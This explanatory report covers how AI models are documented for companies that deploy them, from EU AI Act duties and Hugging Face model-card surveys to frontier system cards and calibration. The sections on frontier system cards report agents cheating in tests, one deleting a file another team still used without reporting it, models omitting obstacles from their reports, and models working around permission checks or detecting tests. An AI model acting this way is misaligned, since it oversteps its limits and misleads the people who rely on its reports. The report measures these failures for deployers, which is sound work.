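Most providers of CV-screening tools don't train their own large language model. One company trains the model, a second builds a screening system on it, and an employer deploys the system. Information about the model can get lost at each handover.

Article 53 already requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Annex XII lists the minimum contents: intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, software and hardware, architecture, number of parameters, formats and sizes of input and output, licence, and some information on the data. None of these items covers how well the model performs or how it fails.

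The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which model providers can sign to show compliance, contains a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each entry as being for authorities, for companies that build on the model, or for both. Authorities get the entries intended for them only if they ask and have a legal reason.

| Information about the model | For the system's provider | For authorities, on request |
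|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | yes | yes |
| Kinds of system it can go into | yes | yes |
| Hardware and software needed | yes | no |
| Type and broad origin of the training data | yes | yes |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | yes | yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | no | yes |
| Measures against bias in the data | no | yes |
| What the provider trained the model to do well | no | yes |
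| Test results, error rates, calibration | no entry | no entry |

The omissions matter for a CV tool. A company that wants to sell one in Greece would want to know how much Greek the training data contained and what the model's provider did about bias. The form has space for about 200 words on each, but only authorities can see the answers. Article 53 requires the model's evaluation results in the file for authorities, but not in the documents for companies that build on the model. The form also recommends only 20 words on the model's architecture, which would not help explain why an applicant scored 35.

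The system's provider can ask for more information. Model providers that signed the code must supply it within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional, if the company needs it to understand the limitations that matter for its product. They can still withhold trade secrets. A company that doesn't get a proper answer can complain to the European Commission. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the procedure. Complaints can't be anonymous, so a small firm that depends on a single model might hesitate to report its supplier. The employer can't use this channel, which is only for companies that build systems on a model.

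The system's provider must therefore produce most of the contents of the instructions by testing its own product. It doesn't need to know the mechanism to do this well. For Tool B, good instructions might include the following (again with invented details):

- The provider tested the tool on 5,000 German-language applications for office jobs, and counted applicants as suitable if two recruiters independently agreed that they were.
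- The tool put forward 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 9 per cent of unsuitable ones.
- It put forward only 40 per cent of suitable applicants with foreign degrees, so a recruiter should read every rejected application from this group.
- Of the applicants who scored between 60 and 70, about a third were suitable.

With these four points, an employer could decide whether to use the tool and which rejections to check. Article 13 clearly requires the instructions to state the tool's intended purpose and some measure of its accuracy. It requires the group results only "when appropriate" and the meaning of the scores only "where applicable". It doesn't mention the definition of a suitable applicant, though one could argue that a metric is incomplete without it.

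That definition may be the most important of these details. If the provider had instead counted applicants as suitable when the company's recruiters invited them to an interview, 90 per cent accuracy would only mean that the tool usually agreed with past recruiters, including in their prejudices. Epic's developers made a similar choice when they dated sepsis to the moment clinicians acted. The employer can't easily correct such a definition later from its own records, because it never learns whether the low-scoring applicants it didn't hire would have been good at the work.

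Testing by the system's provider can make up for much of what the model's provider leaves out, but it finds only the problems that someone thinks to test for. Suppose the model's provider discovers that its model prefers text in its own style. Applicants who used the same model to write their CVs would get higher scores, and a test on CVs from 2020 wouldn't reveal this preference. The form has no entry for it, and the system's provider wouldn't know to ask. Researchers might explain the preference by examining the model's internals, but to decide whether to use the tool, the employer would only need to know that the preference exists and how much it changes the scores. A test that compares the same CVs before and after the model rewrites them could show both.

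The accuracy figures in the instructions can also go out of date if the model's provider releases a new version and the tool switches to it. The code requires model providers to update their documentation for new versions. But the only changes Article 13 specifically requires the instructions to describe are those the system's provider had planned when it first checked that the system met the rules. The article also requires the instructions to be "correct", which they would hardly be with outdated figures, so the system's provider should update them. An employer would still be wise to require these updates in its contract.

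The Commission could fix part of this without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XII as technology develops. It could add entries for test results by language and type of task, and for known failure modes. Model providers already collect much of this information. But a better annex wouldn't cover every CV tool. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that builds on an exempt model has to rely on whatever the model's provider chooses to publish.

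## Model cards of widely downloaded open-weight models

A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may get no information from the developer except a model card. Most downloadable models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights (the numbers set by training) but usually not the training data or code. Many fall under the EU's exemption for free and open-source models, and the developer often doesn't know who uses them.

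Developers publish most of these models on Hugging Face, a website that displays each model's card on the model's page. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reported that the site held more than 2.9 million public models.

### The 500 most downloaded models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026.

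| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6 per cent |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0 per cent |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2 per cent |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2 per cent |

An acceptable use policy lists what the developer forbids, such as fraud or military use. Like the licence, it covers what a company may do with the model. Of these four rows, only the one on safety concerns how the model behaves.

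The researchers measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories from a list by NIST, the US standards institute. The figure of 75.2 per cent apparently comes from this search. The most common categories were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256); and harmful bias (183).

Probably fewer than half of all popular cards discuss weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a card contains only this invented sentence: "The model has strong coding capabilities, learned from synthetic data and runs in any Python environment." It would score in four categories without mentioning any risk.

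| Word | Category it counts towards |
|---|---|
| capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| capabilities | Information security |
| synthetic | Obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| environment | Environmental impacts |

The search also doesn't distinguish warnings from test results. A card with one line saying that the model may hallucinate counts as covering false statements, and so does a card with measured error rates. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that safety sections rely on broad disclaimers and omit the test method, the failures observed and the conditions that make safety worse. The share of cards with useful safety information must be well below 75.2 per cent, but the keyword counts don't show how far below.

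### Whether popular models have better cards

Among the 500 models, download counts explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of risk keywords per card. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

This doesn't mean that popularity and documentation are unrelated across Hugging Face, because all 500 models are extremely popular. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared a much wider range of 66,909 models. The cards of the most downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80 per cent, and contained more code examples and links to papers. Licences show a similar pattern. An analysis cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found one for 32 per cent of 159,000 models. Erfan and colleagues found one for 73 per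 cent of models with more than 100 downloads, and the figure for the top 500 is 85 per cent. (The surveys are from different years, so some of this increase may be due to time.)

A company that picks a popular model can therefore expect a longer card than average. But among very popular models, the download count doesn't indicate which has the better card.

### What other surveys found

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first very large survey of model cards. It covered all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, when more than half of the models had no card. The researchers used keywords to detect whole sections, such as "Limitations" or "Evaluation", rather than single mentions of a risk.

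Two smaller studies judged the content itself. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated each topic on 100 cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) closely compared ten cards with 43 requirements from ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, and the other five belonged to models trending in early 2025.

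Erfan and colleagues instead used software to extract documentation into fixed, machine-readable fields. They ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and counted which fields it filled.

| Survey | Limitations | Safety | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 32,111 cards | 17.4 per cent | No separate count | No count |
| Mamirov and colleagues, 100 cards | Often mentioned, rarely in depth | About 65 per cent, often superficial | About 20 per cent |
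| Puhlfürß and colleagues, 10 cards | On fewer cards than intended uses | Safety measures on a few | None |
| Erfan and colleagues, 97,940 models | 16.7 per cent | 9.8 per cent | None |

The two large surveys found very similar results on limitations, even though they are almost four years apart and used different methods. The results show no sign of improvement, but they don't prove that nothing has changed, because the later survey left out rarely used models.

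The safety figures of 65 and 9.8 per cent differ mostly because they are based on different definitions. Mamirov and colleagues counted any mention of safety, while the software counted only text it classified as an assessment of safety risks. Both close readings found that cards usually contain little of substance on safety and limitations.

The zeros for interpretability are limited evidence that cards leave it out. The software also found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Puhlfürß and colleagues found one on almost every card they read, so its zeros probably reflect what it could extract. And even if a fifth of all cards covered interpretability, a random sample of ten would contain no example about one time in nine. The ten-card study also looked for how a model explains its predictions to users and whether anyone had tested those explanations, which is different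 from mechanistic interpretability. Still, none of the surveys suggests that a typical card contains anything about how the model works inside, beyond its architecture.

### Mentioning a risk and reporting a finding

The model cards of the 100 most downloaded models of 2022 did better than the rest in the survey by Liang and colleagues. Of these cards, 39 per cent had a section on limitations and 47 per cent had one on evaluation. But 89.2 per cent of those limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as that the model was "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer protects the developer but gives no useful information to a company that wants to use the model in production.

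The statements in this table become more useful from top to bottom. The first is Chae and colleagues' example of a typical disclaimer. The second paraphrases a real model card that Liang and colleagues quote. The third is a sample answer from a template that Chae and colleagues propose, and the last is invented.

| Statement | What a deployer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model "may generate harmful content" | Very little, since this is true of nearly every language model |
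| Summaries may leave out the end of texts longer than 1,024 tokens | Split long texts before summarising them |
| The model refuses 95 per cent of direct harmful requests | Estimate how many would get through, as long as users ask directly |
| The model missed the deadline in 12 of 200 contracts, and 10 of the 12 were scans | Have someone read the scanned contracts |

A usable finding can be short, but it should specify a task and a condition, and preferably include a count. The line about 1,024 tokens contains no statistics, but it describes a failure mode precisely enough for a company to avoid it.

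In 2022, only 15.4 per cent of model cards had an evaluation section, and 26.9 per cent of those sections gave results, so about 4 per cent of cards gave results in that section. These results were usually averages over a whole test set.

### Two cards and one use

Suppose a bank wants to run a model on its own computers to write small programs for its staff. It needs to know how often the programs will be wrong, what makes errors more likely, and whether the model's confidence helps predict if a program is correct. It might consider OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has an unusually thorough model card, or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, whose card is closer to a specification sheet.

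When the bank downloads OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* from Hugging Face, it sees a shorter model card than the thorough one OpenAI published. The card on Hugging Face was about 7 kilobytes, or three or four printed pages, and much of it was commands for running the model. The usage policy was a file of 201 bytes, enough for a sentence or two. The thorough card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), is a separate PDF with chapters on the model's architecture, data, training and evaluation. A survey of only the cards on Hugging Face would miss it.

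In the long version, OpenAI reports that the larger model stayed below its thresholds for "High" capability, which concern severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. The bank can't use this test result to estimate how many of its programs will contain bugs. More usefully for the bank, OpenAI also warns that companies may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into its products. The bank therefore can't assume from good experience with ChatGPT that the downloaded model will be equally safe.

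Qwen's card gives the model's number of layers (64), number of parameters (27 billion), maximum text length (262,144 tokens) and benchmark results next to those of earlier Qwen models. These figures help the bank choose hardware and decide whether the new model is worth switching to. They don't describe when the model fails. For instance, the model might make more mistakes well before the text reaches the maximum length.

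Benchmark results can give an error rate, but the bank has to know which benchmark resembles its own work. Google's card for Gemma 3n, a small model from 2025, gives results for two coding benchmarks. The larger of the model's two versions solved 75 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 13.2 per cent of those in LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems. The error rate for writing code is therefore 25 per cent on one benchmark and 87 per cent on the other, and neither benchmark's problems are much like a bank's programs.

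The results can also depend on the settings that control how freely the model chooses each next word. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the card for another Qwen3.6 model recommended two different sets of these settings for the same kind of task. A bank that wanted to repeat the published tests wouldn't know which set to use.

None of these scores helps answer the bank's question about confidence. But because the bank has the weights, it can read the probability of every word the model writes and test on a few hundred graded programs whether low probabilities go with errors. It can also train a probe on the activations, but the first two steps require no interpretability research and are probably enough for a purchase decision.

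### What fine-tuning and compression do to a card

Companies often don't run the model that the developer tested. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or download a compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed copy fits on much cheaper hardware. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 31.1 per cent of the less-liked models were compressed, compared with 14.7 per cent of the most-liked.

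Both steps change the weights, so every measurement on the card was made on a different model. Compression rounds the weights, which may barely change the average score even if it changes which questions the model gets right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original answers 850 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the compressed copy answers 840. The copy might have lost 60 right answers and gained 50 new ones. If most of the 60 were in Greek, a company using the model in Greek would notice far more than a one-point drop. Calibration can shift too, so a confidence threshold chosen for the original may be wrong for the copy.

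Fine-tuning can change behaviour much more, because it is meant to. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes may improve the model's summaries but unintentionally weaken its refusals. Chae and colleagues stress that derived models don't automatically inherit safety properties, and that a little extra training can degrade those properties. They state this as a premise and don't measure how often or how severely the properties degrade.

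A model card's text carries over easily to the cards of modified versions. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, note that cards for fine-tuned and compressed models often extend the original model's card. The page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF*, a compressed copy, repeats Qwen's announcement, including the line in which "we" are pleased to share the model and the promise of more fluent and precise coding. A reader could easily take this as a description of the copy rather than the original.

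A copied model card can be as complete as the original and still contain no test of the model it accompanies. Automatic completeness scores don't detect this problem and may even be higher for such cards. In the survey by Erfan and colleagues, 269 models shared the highest score, and many of them were compressed or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma.

A company that uses a derived model should look for the date and exact model version behind every figure. If the figures come from the original model, they are a reason to try the derived one, but the company has to repeat the tests that matter to it.

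### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models, with a fixed template. It has three main parts.

- Heritage covers which model this one derives from and which other models influenced it, for example by writing its training examples or scoring its answers.
- Alignment provenance covers how the developer trained the model to behave well, stage by stage, and whether the feedback came from people or from another AI model.
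- Tested behaviour covers what the model did when testers made harmful requests directly, in other words, as role-play or over several turns. The developer also gives the size of the test, its date and who or what judged the answers.

The template also has spaces for specific failure modes and for what nobody has tested. Anyone who modifies the model is supposed to rerun the safety tests and update the card instead of copying it.

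A model's heritage can affect a deployer's decision. If the bank uses a second model to check the first one's programs, it would want to know whether the second learned from the first one's output, because the two may then miss the same errors. The bank could find this out by testing both on the same tasks, but reading a line on the model card would take much less work.

For the bank's other questions, the safety card is a modest improvement. The section on failure modes would help if developers filled it in honestly. But the template excludes performance benchmarks unrelated to safety, makes quantitative safety benchmarks optional and omits calibration. A developer could complete it in full without disclosing how often the model writes a faulty program. The researchers designed it this way because their main concern is misuse, so a deployer would also need a good ordinary card.

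### Cost and incentives

Writing a model card takes little time. Liang and colleagues report that a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking 40 minutes per card on average. Language models can reduce the work further. Toma and colleagues had one write 48 cards from the models' papers and files. Just over half were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The generated cards resembled the human ones less in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which deployers need most.

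Testing is the expensive part of documenting a model. Neither an employee with 40 minutes nor a language model can report a failure rate that nobody has measured. Mamirov and colleagues note that thorough documentation takes dedicated teams for safety tests, data records and versions. Unlike a laboratory with thousands of staff, a student who shares a fine-tuned model for free cannot afford such teams, and might stop sharing the model if thorough documentation were required. It would be reasonable to ask the student only for the original model's name, the changes made and a clear statement that nobody has retested the result.

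Chae and colleagues also consider the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone and crowd out more useful information. They reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable. This reply is only partly convincing, because hospitals are sophisticated buyers too, and the US government repealed its labels for them after finding no evidence that anyone had used the labels.

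Incentives are probably the harder problem. A developer who reports that a model fails on 12 per cent of contracts looks worse than a rival who tested nothing. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers see the card mainly as marketing. Developers might have more reason to write good documentation if it attracted users, but the evidence that it does is mixed. After the employee's new cards went online, downloads rose by 29 per cent for a batch of 16 models, while a batch of 26 showed no gain over similar models without new cards. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may explain the second result, but the first could instead be due to chance.

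Chae and colleagues would rely on outside audits, badges for well-documented models and better placement in search results. Hugging Face could check cheaply whether a card is complete, since Mamirov and colleagues had language models score the public documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. But a badge for completeness would encourage developers to fill in every field, even if only with vague disclaimers. A badge for reporting results on a shared test would be harder to earn with empty text. It would also make developers who disclose failures less likely to look worse than their competitors, because every developer who wanted the badge would have to disclose its own.

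## System cards of frontier models

The developers of the most capable models test them far more than most publishers on Hugging Face test theirs, and they describe the tests at length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages. A bank or hospital would want to learn from it how often the model gives wrong answers, whether it answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It would also look for whether an instruction hidden in an email can hijack the model, whether the model cheats, how well it handles long tasks, and what has changed since the last version.

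New system cards come out every few months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a launch date of 9 November, 69 days after the date on the 5.1 card. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

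### What the pages are about

The table of contents shows how Anthropic divided the Fable 5.1 card, leaving out the introduction and appendix.

| Chapter | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks (weapons, AI that speeds up AI research) | 31 | 16 per cent |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | 7 per cent |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 18 | 9 per cent |
| Misuse of agents, prompt injection | 13 | 7 per cent |
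| Alignment | 49 | 26 per cent |
| The model's welfare | 27 | 14 per cent |
| Capabilities | 40 | 21 per cent |

The first two chapters, on the most severe dangers, fill 45 pages, or 23 per cent of the system card. Everyday failures take up about 16 pages, or 8 per cent, spread over several chapters. Five of those pages cover honesty, including one on factual errors, nine cover prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in a text it reads, and about two cover misleading statements to users. The capabilities chapter can also help a deployer whose work resembles the benchmarks.

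OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has similar proportions. It has one page on hallucinations, two on prompt injection, and a 28-page chapter on monitorability, meaning whether people can notice misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. The assessment of catastrophic risks starts on page 71. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI moved that assessment ahead of the chapters on the model's behaviour.

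Page counts are a crude measure, because an error rate needs only one line. The emphasis is also reasonable for a public document, because no single customer can check whether a model helps people build weapons. The law encourages this emphasis too. Anthropic's framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice covers systemic risk, so a card can satisfy regulators without being much use to a bank.

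Useful findings sometimes appear in chapters that a deployer might skip. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one from the newer card's chapter on biological threats. Anthropic concluded from an exercise with outside participants that Mythos 5.2 is very good at literature reviews and computational analysis but poorly calibrated about novelty. It overrates small variations on existing work and cites papers that are only loosely relevant. A drug company would want to know this before using the model to rank research ideas.

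### The same questions for three developers

The answers in the next table come mainly from the summaries and announcements that a purchasing committee is likely to read. The full chapters contain more figures. Google's entries on facts and long tasks come from its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, an older model. One row adds outside measurements from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security startup Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests. A dash marks a missing answer.

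| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and abstentions on facts | Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, with more right and more wrong answers; no rates | – | Gemini 3 Pro: 72.1 per cent on SimpleQA Verified; no abstention rate |
| Calibration | Mythos 5.2: poor about novelty; no figure | – | – |
| Injected instructions | Mythos 5.1: Anthropic's most robust model on an outside benchmark; no rate | – | – |
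| Cheating and overstepping, developer's figures | Mythos 5.1: worked around safeguards or permission checks in under 0.01 per cent of monitored completions | GPT-6 Astra: went beyond the authorised target in 0 per cent of cases | – |
| Cheating, Gray Swan's figures | Fable 5.2: 4.1 per cent | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8 per cent | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0 per cent |
| Long tasks | Mythos 5.1: fewer false claims of completion than earlier models; no rate | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro: earned $5,478 on average in a simulated vending business |
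| A change for the worse | Mythos 5.1: less honest under pressure than recent models | GPT-6.2: omits known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra | – |

Most of the answers compare a model with its predecessor. This suits a customer who knows the predecessor well, but a new customer can't work out an error rate from "abstains less often than Mythos 5".

Anthropic reports that the net accuracy of Mythos 5.1 was slightly below that of Mythos 5, within the margin of error. Even a customer who knows Mythos 5 could misread this result. Net accuracy is presumably the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so two models with similar scores can differ in how often they are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 questions Mythos 5 got 60 right and 15 wrong and left 25 unanswered, while Mythos 5.1 got 65 right and 21 wrong and left 14 unanswered. Their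 net scores are 45 and 44. But if a wrong answer costs a bank five times as much as a right one earns it, Mythos 5 scores −15 and Mythos 5.1 scores −40. The bank needs the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions separately to apply its own costs.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the figure for long tasks. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. That score suggests that a company should expect a good deal of unfinished or faulty work, so it matters a lot whether the model reports this. If an agent couldn't open three of forty invoices and leaves that out of its report, nobody knows to check them. This makes the change in GPT-6.2 important, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the system card's headline findings. The card also has a section called "Blocker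 Deception", presumably on the same behaviour.

Some of the most practical information isn't in system cards. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, lists symptoms and links each one to a section on what to do. For example, the model may end its turn before the work is done, or repeat existing code instead of merging it. This is close to a list of failure modes, but the guide doesn't say how often each symptom occurs.

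### Cheating rates from inside and outside the laboratory

Anthropic's figure of under 0.01 per cent and Gray Swan's 4.1 per cent differ by a factor of more than 400, but they don't contradict each other. The first is for 5.1 and the second for 5.2, and, more importantly, their denominators differ. Anthropic counted certain kinds of workaround among all the completions it monitored during internal use, most of which probably gave the model no occasion for one. Gray Swan puts agents in scenarios where they can cheat and counts how often they do.

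A deployer can use both kinds of figure. If a bank's agents produced a million completions a month and behaved like those at Anthropic, where the rate was below 0.01 per cent, the bank could expect fewer than 100 incidents a month. Gray Swan's rate is a better guide to a particular job that is hard to do honestly and offers a shortcut.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

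| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 per cent |

With only 25 scenarios, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent, but not the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. The three Google models also differ so much that a company can't judge a model by its developer.

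Gray Swan's headline figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it can hide failures that are concentrated in a few of them. A model would score 8 per cent if it cheated in 8 per cent of the runs of every scenario, or if it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the rest. In the second case, a company could keep the model away from those two kinds of task. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for a company to judge whether the scenarios resemble its own work.

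Definitions also differ between testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model checks the record of each run for cheating. It may miss cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. AISI and Gray Swan may therefore report different rates for the same model.

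OpenAI's 0 per cent deserves some caution too. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, though OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that customers get. The drop to 0 per cent is a big improvement, but a zero still has a margin of error. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A clean record over 100 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. OpenAI added a similar warning to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it. According to the change log, the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and readers should weigh it against signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

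### Measuring the calibration of a model that writes prose

Anyone with enough cases can check the calibration of a sepsis alert, because it outputs a score. To check the calibration of a language model, which outputs sentences, researchers first have to get a number from the model, and they have several ways to do this.

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it assigns to each letter. This is precise, but customers rarely ask multiple-choice questions, and some providers don't reveal the probabilities.
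2. They ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and may not reflect anything else about the model.
3. They ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree.
4. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true".

Agreement between answers is hard to count in prose, because "30 June" and "the last day of June" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a language model group the answers by meaning. They then calculated how spread out the groups were:

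H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a bank asks ten times when a contract expires. If all ten answers mean 30 June, H is 0. If seven mean 30 June, two mean 31 July and one means 31 May, H is 0.80. Ten different dates would give 2.30. The bank could send every contract above some value to a lawyer. But the method only catches answers that vary. A model that misreads the same clause the same way every time also gets an H of 0.

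Calibration is even harder to measure in longer answers. A report on a company may contain forty claims, some accurate and some invented, so a single confidence figure for the whole text is of little use. Someone has to split the text into claims and check each one, which takes far more work than marking multiple-choice answers. Good calibration on an exam therefore doesn't show that the model is well calibrated when it writes prose.

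### Why training can damage calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can worsen calibration. It gives GPT-4's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on multiple-choice exam questions at two stages. After pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, the error was 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, it was 0.074, about ten times as high.

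The two stages reward different things. Suppose the model has learned that answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and B the other 30, and let q be the probability it gives to A. Pre-training uses a logarithmic score, so the expected score is

0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.7. The model does best by giving the true frequency. Now suppose that post-training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The expected reward is

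0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always answering A, and a reader of its probabilities would see near-certainty where 70 per cent was warranted. Real post-training is more complicated and usually stops well short of this extreme, but it pulls in that direction.

A badly calibrated model's scores often still contain information about how likely its answers are to be correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that an Anthropic assistant model looked badly calibrated, but that dividing its raw scores by 2.5 largely fixed this. Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of correction on image networks. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that the percentages assistants stated in words were often better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

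Results were worse on harder questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Models asked to state their confidence as a percentage consistently overstated it, though larger models did so less. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of the time on expert-level questions. GPT-4o got about 3 per cent right with a calibration error of 89 per cent, so it was highly confident in nearly all of its wrong answers. The researchers had kept only questions that leading models failed, which selects for confident errors, so a company shouldn't expect anything like 89 per cent on ordinary work. The result still shows that a model's stated confidence may hardly fall when questions get much harder.

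### How scoring rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two causes, the first of which arises in pre-training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen such a fact only once can't reliably tell it from a plausible false one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pre-trained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

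That explains why models make errors, but they could still learn to say "I don't know". The second cause is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who want to lead the rankings therefore have a reason to release a model that always answers.

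OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Wrong | 26 per cent | 75 per cent |
| No answer | 52 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

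By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. It also makes almost three times as many errors, and most deployers would want the other model.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. In the table, both models score below zero at that price, so each would have done better to answer nothing. A deployer can work out t from its own costs, as with urgent messages, and test whether the model respects it.

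Gemini 3 Pro shows why the abstention rate matters. Google's card reports that the model scored 72.1 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, far ahead of the rival models in the card. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also counted abstentions when it tested the model on its own factual questions. The model got 53 per cent right, again an excellent result. On the other 47 per cent, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time instead of abstaining, so about 41 per cent of all its responses were wrong. A committee that read only the accuracy figure would have missed the model's main weakness.

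Developers can also change the reward during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model state a confidence q with each answer and gave it the reward

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then works out as p². The model gains by stating its confidence honestly, and it still gains by picking the answer most likely to be right. On questions that require several facts, the calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model trained only on right and wrong. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent instead of 63.0. This was a small model on research benchmarks, but it suggests that poor calibration isn't the price of a capable model.

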